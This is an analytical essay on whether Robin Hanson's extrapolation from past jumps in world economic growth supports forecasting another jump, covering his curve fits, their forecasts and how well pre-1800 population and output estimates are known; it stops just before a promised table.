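# Can past jumps in the world economy's growth rate support a forecast of another?

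## What are the three doubling times, and what has been forecast from them?

A common account of economic history divides the human past into three periods. People foraged for nearly all of it, some settled down to farm about 10,000 years ago, and industry became the main source of growth within the past few centuries. The world economy doubled roughly every 200,000 years under foraging and every 900 years under farming, and it has doubled about every 18 years under industry. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1998 that a fourth period may follow, in which the economy would double in weeks or months.

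People who build artificial intelligence now commonly forecast very fast growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite several forecasts, from 10 to 100 percent a year, but consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Even at 100 percent growth, the economy would double once a year, much more slowly than Hanson's series implies.

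### Rates, modes and jumps

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, and it then always takes the same time to double, whatever its starting size. If this doubling time is T years, the annual growth rate is 2^(1/T) − 1, which for slow growth is close to 69 percent divided by T. Annual growth is therefore about 0.00035 percent for foraging, which has a doubling time of 200,000 years, about 0.08 percent for farming, at 900 years, and about 3.9 percent for industry, at 18 years. Over a life of seventy years, total output would rise by about 0.025 percent under foraging, by 5 or 6 percent under farming, and almost fifteenfold under industry.

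The doubling times are for world product, the value of everything humanity produces in a year. Hanson's examples in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) are bananas, submarines and magazine articles. Nobody kept accounts in the Stone Age, so economists infer early world product from population, reasoning that most people lived near subsistence and extra output soon led to more people. The foraging estimate is based on only two population figures and the assumption that growth between them was fairly steady. Hanson took a population of about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and about 4 million modern humans at the start of farming. That is a 400-fold rise, or between eight and nine doublings, which works out to one about every 230,000 years.

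A growth mode is a long period in which world product grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. A jump is a change from one mode to a faster one, and the jump factor is the old doubling time divided by the new one. The doubling time fell from 200,000 years under foraging to 900 years under farming, a factor of about 222, and then to 18 years under industry, a factor of 50. The log jump is the number of times the doubling time halved, which is 7.8 for the move to farming and 5.6 for the move to industry. Three doubling times give only two jumps, so there is no third jump to check them against.

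The naive extrapolation assumes that the next jump will be as large as one of the last two, which shortened the doubling time by factors of 222 and 50. Dividing the current doubling time of 18 years, or about 6,570 days, by 222 gives a new doubling time of about 30 days, and dividing it by 50 gives about 130 days. In a year, the economy would grow some 5,000-fold with a 30-day doubling time and about sevenfold with a 130-day one. Even sevenfold growth would be unlike anything on record, but a reader who planned for one of these outcomes would not be well prepared for the other.

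### Which numbers go in

The round figures are one of several sets. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two different curves to the same history. One adds exponential terms together. The other, which Hanson preferred, joins them with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) combination, which lets each changeover be sharp or gradual. In his May 2000 revision, the two curves gave noticeably different doubling times. He used other rounded figures in the essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (reposted to a mailing list by Finney, 2004), in the IEEE Spectrum article, and in a later Overcoming Bias post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. The jump factors and the last column in the table are calculated from the doubling times by division.

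| Set of figures | Foraging (years) | Farming (years) | Industry (years) | Jump factors | Next doubling time if the older or the newer jump repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 200,000 | 900 | 18 | 222 and 50 | 30 or 131 days |
| Hanson, May 2000, sum | 230,000 | 860 | 15 | 267 and 57 | 20 or 96 days |
| Hanson, May 2000, CES | 224,000 | 909 | 6.3 | 246 and 144 | 9 or 16 days |
| Essay reposted by Finney | 225,000 | 900 | 15 | 250 and 60 | 22 or 91 days |
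| IEEE Spectrum | 250,000 | 900 | 15 | 278 and 60 | 20 or 91 days |
| Overcoming Bias | 250,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 250 and 67 | 22 or 82 days |

The estimates differ most for industry, even though it is the only period with real statistics, because 15 and 6.3 years describe different things. Fifteen years is roughly how fast the economy was doubling in the twentieth century. The 6.3 years is the doubling time at full industrial speed on the CES curve, which growth has yet to reach because the changeover from farming to industry is still under way. Others get slower figures from recent data. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is close to the 18 years in the round set. Tom Davidson, who studied the prospects for explosive growth at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts growth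 since 1900 at about 3 percent a year, a doubling every 20 to 30 years.

The forecast is especially sensitive to the industrial doubling time, which enters the calculation twice. If A and I are the doubling times under farming and industry, the jump from farming to industry sped up growth by a factor of A / I. A repeat of that jump would make the next doubling time I divided by that factor, or I² / A, so halving I cuts the forecast to a quarter. Hanson's 6.3 years gives a forecast of 16 days, 18 years gives over four months, and Davidson's 3 percent a year (a doubling every 23 years or so) gives more than seven months. The difference between weeks and months comes mostly from how one chooses to describe the present economy.

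The factor by which growth sped up also depends on which economy is measured and whether output is counted in total or per person. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, uses output per person in the United Kingdom, which grew about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, an acceleration of roughly 15 times. World product shows a bigger jump partly because it includes population growth, which also sped up.

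### How Hanson's forecast moved

In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, sent to a mailing list on 5 June 1998, Hanson (1998) suggested that a faster mode might begin within about half a century, and that the economy would then take anywhere from a month to four years to double. That is a modest claim by later standards. The May 2000 draft has a similar range, with its sum of exponentials giving possible next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The longer values arise because that curve splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, in which the doubling time fell from 860 years to 58 and then from 58 to 15. Repeating the second step gives four years.

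The CES curve has no such intermediate step, and Hanson used it to forecast a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but some of that precision depends on a value from outside the economic series. The 2.1-week figure assumes a repeat of the jump from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, to the growth of foraging humans. Hanson acknowledged that brain size is not world product.

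Hanson revised the abstract several times during 2000, each time making the forecast of a jump more tentative, though the jump itself, if anything, got bigger. In March, Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, wrote that within the next century "we should expect" a new mode with a doubling time of weeks. In a follow-up message in April, he changed this to "likely to see" and admitted that the prediction was fantastic and radical. The May abstract has "may see". By December, he was writing that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within a century, now with a doubling time in days.

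Hanson also made a second argument in those years that pointed to a later date. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) reasoned from the supply and demand for investment capital that very fast growth was about a century and a half away, and doubted that any single technology could bring it on quickly. When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, which described machines able to do human work as a likely trigger, he asked how Hanson would reconcile it with that doubt.

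The essay itself makes the most extreme forecast of the series, a new mode within about seventy years in which output doubles every 7 to 16 days. The 16-day figure matches the CES curve. The 7-day figure requires dividing an industrial doubling time of about six years by a jump factor of 300, and Hanson finds a factor that large only when he compares the growth of animal brains with the expansion of the universe. He also sketched a comparatively gradual changeover, in which world growth might be 6 percent in 2040, a noticeably different 8 percent in 2042, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046.

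In the 2008 article, Hanson widened the range to between a week and a month, assuming that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold from a doubling time of about 15 years. But that speedup would give a range of 22 days to three months. Starting from about six years would give roughly nine days to five weeks, which is much closer to the published range, so Hanson may have inadvertently gone back to the underlying CES figure. Hanson did not explain the difference.

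In his later blog posts, Hanson settles on a doubling time of about a month for the next growth mode. In the Overcoming Bias post on factories, he forecasts that the next transition will come sometime in roughly the next century, and that within five years of its onset the economy will double every month or faster. He expects the new mode to last only "a year or so" because he assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, and ten or so monthly doublings take most of a year. He also refers there to five past disturbances to steady growth, having added animal brains and the growth of genomes to the list. But his list contains five modes, with only four jumps between them, and two of those jumps happened before there was any human economy.

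### What the forecast takes for granted

A sentence like "within a century the economy will double every month" answers three questions at once:

- whether growth will jump again at all;
- how large the jump would be if it came;
- when it would come.

The factors by which growth sped up in past jumps are at least the right kind of evidence about the size of another. To estimate its date, Hanson uses the number of times world product doubled in each mode, which he put in 2008 at nine for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. The record offers much less evidence about whether another jump will happen. The two past jumps show that such jumps are possible, but the three doubling times would be the same if the economy had already reached its maximum growth rate.

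Hanson's May 2000 abstract states two conditions for the forecast. A faster mode must be possible, and modes must be comparable in how much the economy grows during them and in how much faster each new one is. Holden Karnofsky, who quotes the final version of the paper in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, finds no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess about what happens if they do. For example, someone might be 90 percent sure that the economy would double in under six months if the pattern continued, but only 10 percent sure that it will continue. They would then put 9 percent on such growth arriving by this route, and the arithmetic of jump factors could not raise their 10 percent estimate that the pattern will continue.

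The past jumps can weaken one objection, that the forecast is too strange to take seriously. Hanson replies that a similar forecast would have sounded just as strange to foragers or farmers. Clancy reports the same argument in current debates about AI, where people cite the industrial revolution as a reason for humility about ruling out a tenfold acceleration, though he thinks the analogy is misleading. Even if the reply works, it only removes a reason for putting the probability near zero, and doesn't show what the probability should be. Hanson conceded in the 2004 essay that an economy doubling every week or two is hard to take seriously without at least a sketch of how it could happen, and he looked for one in machines that could do nearly all human work.

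## How was the growth-mode model fitted, and how have its predictions fared?

If the next jump in growth is as large as the one from farming to industry, Hanson's sum of exponentials gives a new doubling time for world product of about three months, and his CES curve gives about two weeks. He fitted both to the same history of world product, so the sixfold difference comes from his choice of how to join one growth mode to the next.

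### The data

The May 2000 draft of Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* gives the data, formulas and full results, and is the source of both tables of results and all the error figures. Most of the data came from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) by J. Bradford De Long, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley. De Long multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of output per person. From 1820 onwards he used output figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison. For earlier years he estimated output per person from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person, and he assumed that the same relationship had held before. His preferred figures for output per person stay between $89 and $195 until 1800, so the early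 part of the series is close to a population series in different units.

Hanson kept De Long's estimates from 10,000 BC onwards and replaced the three older ones with two from more recent research: 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC. These figures imply fairly steady growth, with population doubling about every 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and about every 250,000 years from then until 10,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points, which are very unevenly spaced. About a third of De Long's dates fall after 1800, while only two points cover the period before 10,000 BC.

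De Long published more than one version of his estimates, and the one Hanson used includes a large adjustment for new goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his own words. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over the two centuries. The adjustment raises the growth in world product between 1900 and 2000 from 19-fold to 37-fold, and shortens the doubling time for 1950 to 2000 from just under 18 years to 15. That is about the difference between Hanson's usual figure for industry and the one in the round set. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses the version without the adjustment.

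### A sum of four exponentials

Hanson's simpler curve adds several exponentials together:

Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + A₄·2^(t/T₄)

Y is world product, t is time in years, each T is a term's doubling time, and each A sets its term's size at the starting date. Every term is present throughout, but a term with a short doubling time starts tiny and later overtakes the rest. The curve has four terms with two free parameters each, for a total of eight.

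He chose the parameters by least squares on logarithms, minimizing the sum over all dates of the squared difference between the logarithm of estimated world product and the logarithm of the curve's value. Logarithms are necessary because world product rose more than a millionfold over the period, so without them the fit would depend almost entirely on the last few decades. On a log scale, a curve that is twice the estimate has the same error in 5000 BC as in 1950.

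| Sum of exponentials, May 2000 | Doubling time (years) | Largest term from | Log jump from the term before | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BC | – | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| No name given | 58 | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

The 58-year term does not correspond to any recognised economic era. Hanson found it hard to interpret and concluded that it was there to slow the transition from farming to industry. In De Long's preferred series, annual growth was about 0.6 percent in the second half of the eighteenth century, 2.3 percent in the second half of the nineteenth and 4.7 percent in the second half of the twentieth. A sum of only an 860-year term and a 15-year term would produce most of that increase within a single century. When Hanson left out the 58-year term, the fit became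 visibly much worse.

The exact figure of 58 years deserves little weight. Varah (1982) showed in *On Fitting Exponentials by Nonlinear Least Squares* that when a sum of exponentials is fitted this way, the best solution may not be unique and can be extremely sensitive to the data. A rather different pair of doubling times might have fitted the data almost as well as 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term also doesn't add a jump to the historical record, since it only splits the move from farming to industry in two.

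### The CES curve

The CES formula makes the extra term unnecessary. It combines two growing quantities x and y as

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where the power a sets how sharp the changeover is. When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When a is above 1, the larger of the two quantities counts for more than it would in a sum, and the changeover is more abrupt. At the extreme, with a infinitely large, the result is just whichever quantity is larger. When a is between 0 and 1, the smaller quantity still makes a considerable difference, and the changeover takes longer. Hanson took a value above 1 as a sign that the new way of producing things replaced the old one, and a value below 1 as a sign that the two helped each other. To join three modes, he combined foraging with farming and then combined the result with industry.

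| CES curve, May 2000 | Doubling time (years) | Largest part from | Log jump from the mode before | Doublings of world product | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BC | – | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The model again has eight free parameters: three starting sizes, three doubling times and two powers. Hanson had therefore replaced the unexplained exponential with two powers that have an economic meaning. Farming took land and labour away from foraging, which is consistent with a power of 2.4. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming, which is consistent with a low power.

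The low power also explains why the industrial doubling time is so short. Under the CES formula, the growth rate of the whole is an average of the growth rates of the two parts, weighted in proportion to x^a and y^a. At a power of 0.094, the ratio of industry's weight to farming's doubles only about every 67 years, although industry itself doubles every 6.3. Industry's weight reaches 10 percent around 1806 and 50 percent in 2020, but it doesn't reach 90 percent until about 2234. A doubling time of 6.3 years means that industry grows by 11.6 percent a year, but with half the weight still on farming in 2020, the whole economy would grow by only about 5.7 percent that year. So the curve can fit the twentieth century quite well even though nobody has ever seen the world economy grow at anything like 11.6 percent.

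Hanson's forecast that the economy's doubling time will fall to days or weeks is rather odd, because it starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years. On his own curve, growth would not reach even 10 percent a year until around 2200, long after he expected the next jump, so the economy would jump from a growth rate well below the one his forecast assumes.

It is also hard to interpret x and y as the old economy and the new one. When the two parts are equal, the formula makes the whole 2^(1/a) times the size of either. That is twice the size when a is 1, which is ordinary addition, but about 1,600 times when a is 0.094. In 2020, the farming part and the industrial part would each equal less than a thousandth of world product, and nearly all the rest would come from their interaction. Hanson saw a related problem. If industry only overtakes farming in 2020, much of what people would normally call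 industry must belong to the old mode.

The industrial figures hardly changed between drafts, but the foraging figure did. The March 2000 version of the CES table, which a reader quoted in a reply to Hanson on a mailing list, gives doubling times of 908 years for farming and 6.3 for industry, with the changeover in 2019. It gives 130,000 years for foraging and 1,367,000 for a still earlier mode. By May, Hanson had dropped the earlier mode and raised the foraging figure to 224,000. His December 2000 abstract describes the same pair of curves, with four exponentials in the sum and three in the CES version, and says that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the last.

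### Which curve fits better?

Hanson reported an average error of 1.8 percent for the sum of exponentials and 1.7 percent for the CES curve. He also tried a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising until it becomes infinite at a finite date. Its average error was 10 percent, and the fitted date was 2004.

These percentages probably do not refer to world product. In De Long's series, world product fell by 9 percent between 1000 and 1300, while a curve with an 860-year doubling time rises by 27 percent over the same period. So the curve must be off by at least 15 percent at one or both dates, and the series has other swings of similar size. Hanson doesn't define the measure in the May draft, but an error expressed as a share of the logarithm would be much smaller. He attributed most of the misses to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which neither curve is meant to describe.

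A curve with a smaller average error is not necessarily more credible. Comparing curves requires a model of the errors, including how large they are likely to be and whether a miss in one century makes a similar miss in the next more likely. Roodman credits only one earlier study of very long-run growth, by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, with using econometrics to fit its model to the data. He objects that even Kremer added an error term to a smooth curve without working out how a shock at one date would affect later growth. The objection applies more strongly to Hanson, who had no error model. His parameters have no standard errors, so a reader cannot tell whether the uncertainty around his figure of 6.3 years is a few months or a decade.

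The data are only weak evidence for choosing his CES curve, which forecasts two weeks, over the sum, which forecasts three months. The CES curve has the same number of parameters, and its total squared error is 8.5 percent smaller. By a rough calculation, the data would be about 11 times as likely under the CES curve if the 54 errors were independent and normally distributed. But fluctuations lasting centuries push neighbouring points in the same direction, so the errors are not independent. If the 54 points contained only as much information as 15 independent ones, the ratio would fall to about two to one.

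The hyperbola did much worse. It has only three free parameters in its general form, while each of Hanson's curves has eight, but the gap between 10 percent and 1.8 percent is probably too large for the extra parameters to explain. The gap still does little to show whether growth came in separate modes or sped up continuously with random disturbances, because the hyperbola Hanson fitted had no disturbances.

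Roodman's other objection is that the sum, taken literally, implies that the processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, each growing at its own constant rate but still too small to notice. Going backwards in time, the industrial term shrinks to about a dollar's worth of output a year in the early 1300s, and the farming term to a dollar a year around 29,000 BC. Two million years ago, the industrial term would have been a fraction of a dollar with some 40,000 zeros after the decimal point.

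Hanson could have chosen other interpretations. A new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy might have more chances to discover one. Either would explain why industry did not begin in the Stone Age. But the exponential term would then describe only what happened after industry had started, and we could not infer from the fit what size or technology the next mode needs.

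Hanson also looked for activities that grew at industrial speed before the whole economy did, since a new growth mode might start as a small sector inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that organised science was the source of the industrial mode. It is indeed weak, because he had several measures to choose from. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20, while the industrial doubling time ranged from 6 to 15 years across the two curves.

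### Forecasting the past

Hanson tested both curves by refitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the next hundred years. The sum of exponentials gave 35-fold growth by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the CES curve gave only 22-fold. The CES curve's estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, but it put the changeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. He still preferred the CES curve, even though it did worse on the test.

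The 35-fold forecast is impressive for a curve fitted without any twentieth-century data, but De Long's adjustment for new goods accounts for some of its success. The adjustment doubles the measured growth multiple for both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A curve fitted to nineteenth-century data would pick up this extra growth, which continues at the same rate in the data used to check the forecast. Without the adjustment, actual growth over the forecast period is 19-fold. One would have to refit the curves to the unadjusted series to know how well they would have predicted it.

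By 1900, the economy had also been speeding up for more than a century, so the test shows whether the curves could follow a jump already under way. Forecasting a third jump is harder because it means predicting the jump before it begins. A curve fitted to data only up to 1700 would probably include only foraging and farming. It would then predict that world product would double every 900 years, growing by about 26 percent over the next three centuries. In De Long's preferred series, it grew about 410-fold. Because a curve of this kind can't produce a new mode before its effects are in the data, Hanson had to add a separate assumption to forecast one, that the next jump will resemble earlier ones.

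Two jumps allow only one test of that assumption, predicting the second from the first. Someone who knew only that the move to farming had sped up growth 222-fold, and expected the same again, would have divided farming's doubling time of 900 years by 222 and forecast a doubling time for industry of about 4 years. The actual figure in the round set is 18 years. In annual terms, the forecast was growth of nearly 19 percent, and the economy grew 3.9 percent. The forecast would still have been much closer than one that expected farming rates to last forever, but its doubling time was too short by a factor of more than four.

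The same test looks better with the CES figures. Dividing 909 years by the first jump factor of 246 gives 3.7 years, compared with a fitted value of 6.3 years. But the fitted value estimates a speed that the economy hasn't reached, so the test compares two predictions.

The number of doublings in each mode allows a similar test of timing. On the CES curve, foraging lasted 8.9 doublings of world product and farming 7.6. If farming had lasted as many doublings as foraging, industry would have taken over about 1,200 years later than it did (1.3 more doublings at 909 years each). That error is modest relative to the whole farming era, but it would make a forecast useless for planning for the next century.

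### Growth since 2000

Hanson's data ended more than 25 years ago. World growth averaged 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019 and 3.4 percent in 2024–25, according to IMF figures summarised in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports the newest estimates, from October 2026, of 3.5 percent for 2025, with forecasts of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. At those rates the economy doubles every 20 to 23 years, more than three times as long as the 6.3-year doubling time in the CES fit.

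On Hanson's curve the economy is only halfway to the industrial mode, so it would be unfair to count that whole gap against him. The fair comparison is with the curve's own growth rates for these years, which are about 5.1 percent in 2000, 5.7 percent in 2020 and nearly 5.9 percent in 2026. Actual growth has been below 4 percent and, if anything, falling.

The totals show a similar pattern. World product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 on the CES curve and about 2.4-fold on the sum of exponentials, but it actually doubled. Part of the difference is again the adjustment for new goods, which standard output figures leave out. Adding 0.7 percentage points a year for them would raise actual growth to about 2.3-fold, which is close to the sum of exponentials but still well short of the CES curve. The less dramatic sum of exponentials has therefore held up reasonably well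 so far, unlike the CES curve, which produced the forecast of two weeks.

Rival models of accelerating growth have also overpredicted growth. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, found that growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than his model of continuous acceleration would predict from earlier history.

None of this is strong evidence against a third jump, because under Hanson's model a jump would come with almost no warning, and growth in 2026 would look ordinary whether or not one was coming. In the May draft he worked through an example in which a new mode, with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, first has a noticeable effect in 2041. That year it raises the growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value, for example from 4 percent to 4.24 percent. The year before, the increase is less than 0.4 percent of the growth rate, far too small to detect in real statistics.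 By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

The deadlines are also distant. Hanson's 1998 forecast allowed about 50 years, until roughly 2048, and his later versions allow a century. One reader objected that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction. Hanson would still be right if growth took off in 2130, after most people who had heard the forecast had died.

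### A test at the start of farming

Hanson had already answered part of this complaint in *Testing My Growth Model*, the blog post that drew the reader's comment, by proposing to check the model against the distant past. If foraging was a single growth mode and gave way to farming about as smoothly as farming gave way to industry, growth should have accelerated gradually from around 100,000 years ago until farming neared full speed about 5,000 years ago. He compared this with the acceleration between 1600 and 1900. A sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, which many archaeologists had believed in, would count against the model.

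Hanson thought the newer archaeology supported him. The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued in 2000 that modern behaviour goes back some 300,000 years in Africa and did not appear suddenly in Europe. Hanson quoted a later report that hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many objects typical of much later sites.

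The fitted CES curve would fail this test. In the May 2000 draft, the changeover to farming has a power of 2.4 and the changeover to industry a power of 0.094, and Hanson described the first as sharp and the second as smooth. On that curve, growth is still almost exactly at the foraging rate in 10,000 BC. It reaches twice that rate only around 7900 BC, and the main part of the change comes between about 6100 and 3700 BC. An acceleration that began 100,000 years ago would support the blog post's picture, in which all changeovers are about equally smooth, but it would be evidence against the paper's farming parameters.

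The archaeological finds are also only indirect evidence about growth. A spear point shows that someone had a skill, but not how many people there were or how fast their numbers were rising. Measuring growth requires population estimates, and Hanson's series has none between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC.

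## How well are growth rates before 1800 known?

Hanson's series has only two population figures before 10,000 BC, and both are guesses. His doubling time of about 230,000 years for foraging is therefore an average over a very long gap. The average would be the same if the population had grown steadily for two million years, or if it had stayed at 10,000 until quite recently and then grown rapidly.

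### The starting date

If the population grew from 10,000 two million years ago to 4 million in 10,000 BC, it doubled 8.6 times. Large errors in either population matter little, because the number of doublings depends on the logarithm of their ratio. Starting from 100,000 people instead gives 5.3 doublings, or one every 370,000 years. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, put the population before farming at 4 to 10 million. Growth from 10,000 to 10 million gives ten doublings, or one every 200,000 years.

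The starting date matters much more. Fossils of anatomically modern humans go back about 200,000 years. If the 10,000 people lived then, the same 8.6 doublings took about 188,000 years, or 22,000 years each. With a farming doubling time of 900 years, the jump factor from foraging to farming then falls from 256 to 24. *WEEK 2* (De Long 2026), a set of notes for a graduate course, starts with 10,000 foragers only 75,000 years ago. That would make the foraging doubling time about 7,300 years and the jump factor 8.

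The choice of starting date depends partly on what counts as the foraging economy, so better fossils would not settle it. Starting two million years ago includes earlier human species. Starting 200,000 years ago with the same 10,000 people implies that the population had barely grown in the previous 1.8 million years.

Hanson's case for treating the whole two million years as one mode relied on a 2000 genetic study by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues, who could not reject exponential growth from about two million years ago. The University Record's *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest* likewise reports that the genetic data "do not disprove" such growth. This is weak support, since sparse data are consistent with many different histories.

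The other early figure, half a million people, is an estimate for some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Hanson dated it to the midpoint, 750,000 BC, which makes growth look steady. If he had used 1 million BC, the doubling time would have lengthened from 177,000 years before that date to 330,000 years after it. If he had used 500,000 BC, the doubling time would have shortened from 266,000 years to 163,000.

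AI Impacts found that its conclusions about long-run growth did not seem sensitive to the population figures for before 10,000 BC. Hanson's first jump factor is sensitive to these figures because it is directly proportional to the foraging doubling time.

### Genetic evidence

Geneticists can estimate past population sizes from the genomes of living people, because small populations lose genetic variety. They estimate the effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population with the same variety. This number is usually well below the total population.

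Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, applied a new method, FitCoal, to 3,154 genomes. They concluded that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals from around 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. From the end of that bottleneck to 10,000 BC, the population would have doubled about every 69,000 years on average, or somewhat more slowly if the total population was several times the number of breeders. The bottleneck would also be hard to reconcile with Hanson's figure of half a million people in 750,000 BC, because the survivors would have had to double about every 7,000 years to reach that number, unless other human populations made up most of it.

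Other geneticists soon disputed the bottleneck. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, pointed out that Hu and colleagues had found it in African populations but not in others, although the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago. When they simulated a population with only a mild decline, two other methods recovered roughly the right history, but FitCoal estimated a sharp bottleneck that was not in the simulation. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that the bottleneck model fits the data worse than a model without one.

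FitCoal's developers replied in July 2026. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that they tested FitCoal against ten billion simulations and found it far more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their history without a bottleneck. FitCoal also recovered a bottleneck from simulated data that contained one, and the team found no significant difference between African and non-African populations. The last finding answers the objection about Africa. The reply does less to rule out false alarms, because a method that detects real bottlenecks may also report some that never happened.

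A more general problem is that many methods for estimating past population sizes from genomes assume that everyone belonged to one freely mixing population. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, explain that separation between populations can be mistaken for changes in size. For any single population that grows and shrinks, some set of constant-sized populations that split and mix would give the same pattern of common ancestry between pairs of genome copies. Using additional information from along the genome, they inferred that two ancestral populations split about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80 and 20 percent of modern ancestry.

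This makes older genetic curves difficult to interpret. For example, *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reports that effective population size fell between 2 million and 500,000 years ago and recovered by 200,000 years ago. The fall might be real, or it might come from populations separating and merging. Either way, the genetic evidence gives little reason to think the population grew steadily over two million years, and it doesn't provide a reliable alternative to the 230,000-year figure.

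### From people to output

For the farming era, the population estimates are closer together in time, but economists still have to infer output from them. They do so using an argument that goes back to Thomas Malthus, that extra output soon leads to a larger population. If a better plough raises the harvest by a tenth, the population eventually grows by a tenth too, leaving people about as poor as before.

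Kremer's model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) makes this assumption by letting technology limit population. De Long's income estimates also depend on it. When Equitable Growth reprinted *Estimates of World GDP* in 2014, he called them "largely-Malthusian" and wrote that his thinking on a number of issues had changed since 1998. In Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), an ancient historian objects that there is quite a bit of historical evidence against De Long's specific assumptions.

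Errors in the population figures are a bigger worry than errors in income. Even a large error in income would not change the estimated doubling time of output in the farming era much. Gurven and Davison cite an increase from about 4 million people 7,000 years ago to 425 million 500 years ago, which is 6.7 doublings, or one every 970 years. If income per person doubled over that period, output doubled every 840 years. If income halved, output doubled every 1,130 years. A fall in income is possible, since De Long notes that people became shorter, sicker and more unequal when they took up farming.

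### Where the population figures come from

Most of the estimates come from a few books and articles. Kremer's figures going back to 10,000 BC come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and his three earlier figures come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. De Long took his population series from Kremer. Hanson dropped only Deevey's figures, which he called "forty year old speculations from a single source".

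Switching to Angus Maddison's historical estimates would not provide an independent check. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. De Long wrote that choosing another authority would not have mattered because nearly all the long-run estimates were close together, but estimates copied from the same source will agree even if they are wrong.

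As far as Ben Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, most of the farming era, ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

De Long mentioned one exception to the agreement, an estimate by Blaxter for around 5000 BC that was about eight times as high as the others. If the usual figure is 4 million, Blaxter's would be about 32 million. The population would then have doubled only 3.7 times by 1450, or once every 1,700 years instead of every 970. Blaxter's estimate is hard to dismiss because the usual figure may come from one paragraph.

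The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. The usual sources put world population at roughly 4 million in both 10,000 BC and 5000 BC. Population doubled about every 970 years measured from 5000 BC, which is close to Hanson's figure of 900, but every 1,700 years measured from 10,000 BC. Hanson's figure describes the period when farmers already dominated the world economy and leaves out the millennia in which farming was spreading.

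### A 50 percent error in AD 1

Published estimates of the world's population in AD 1 range from about 150 million to 330 million. The table starts from a middle value of 200 million and shows what happens if that value is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It keeps the other populations fixed at 4 million in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1450.

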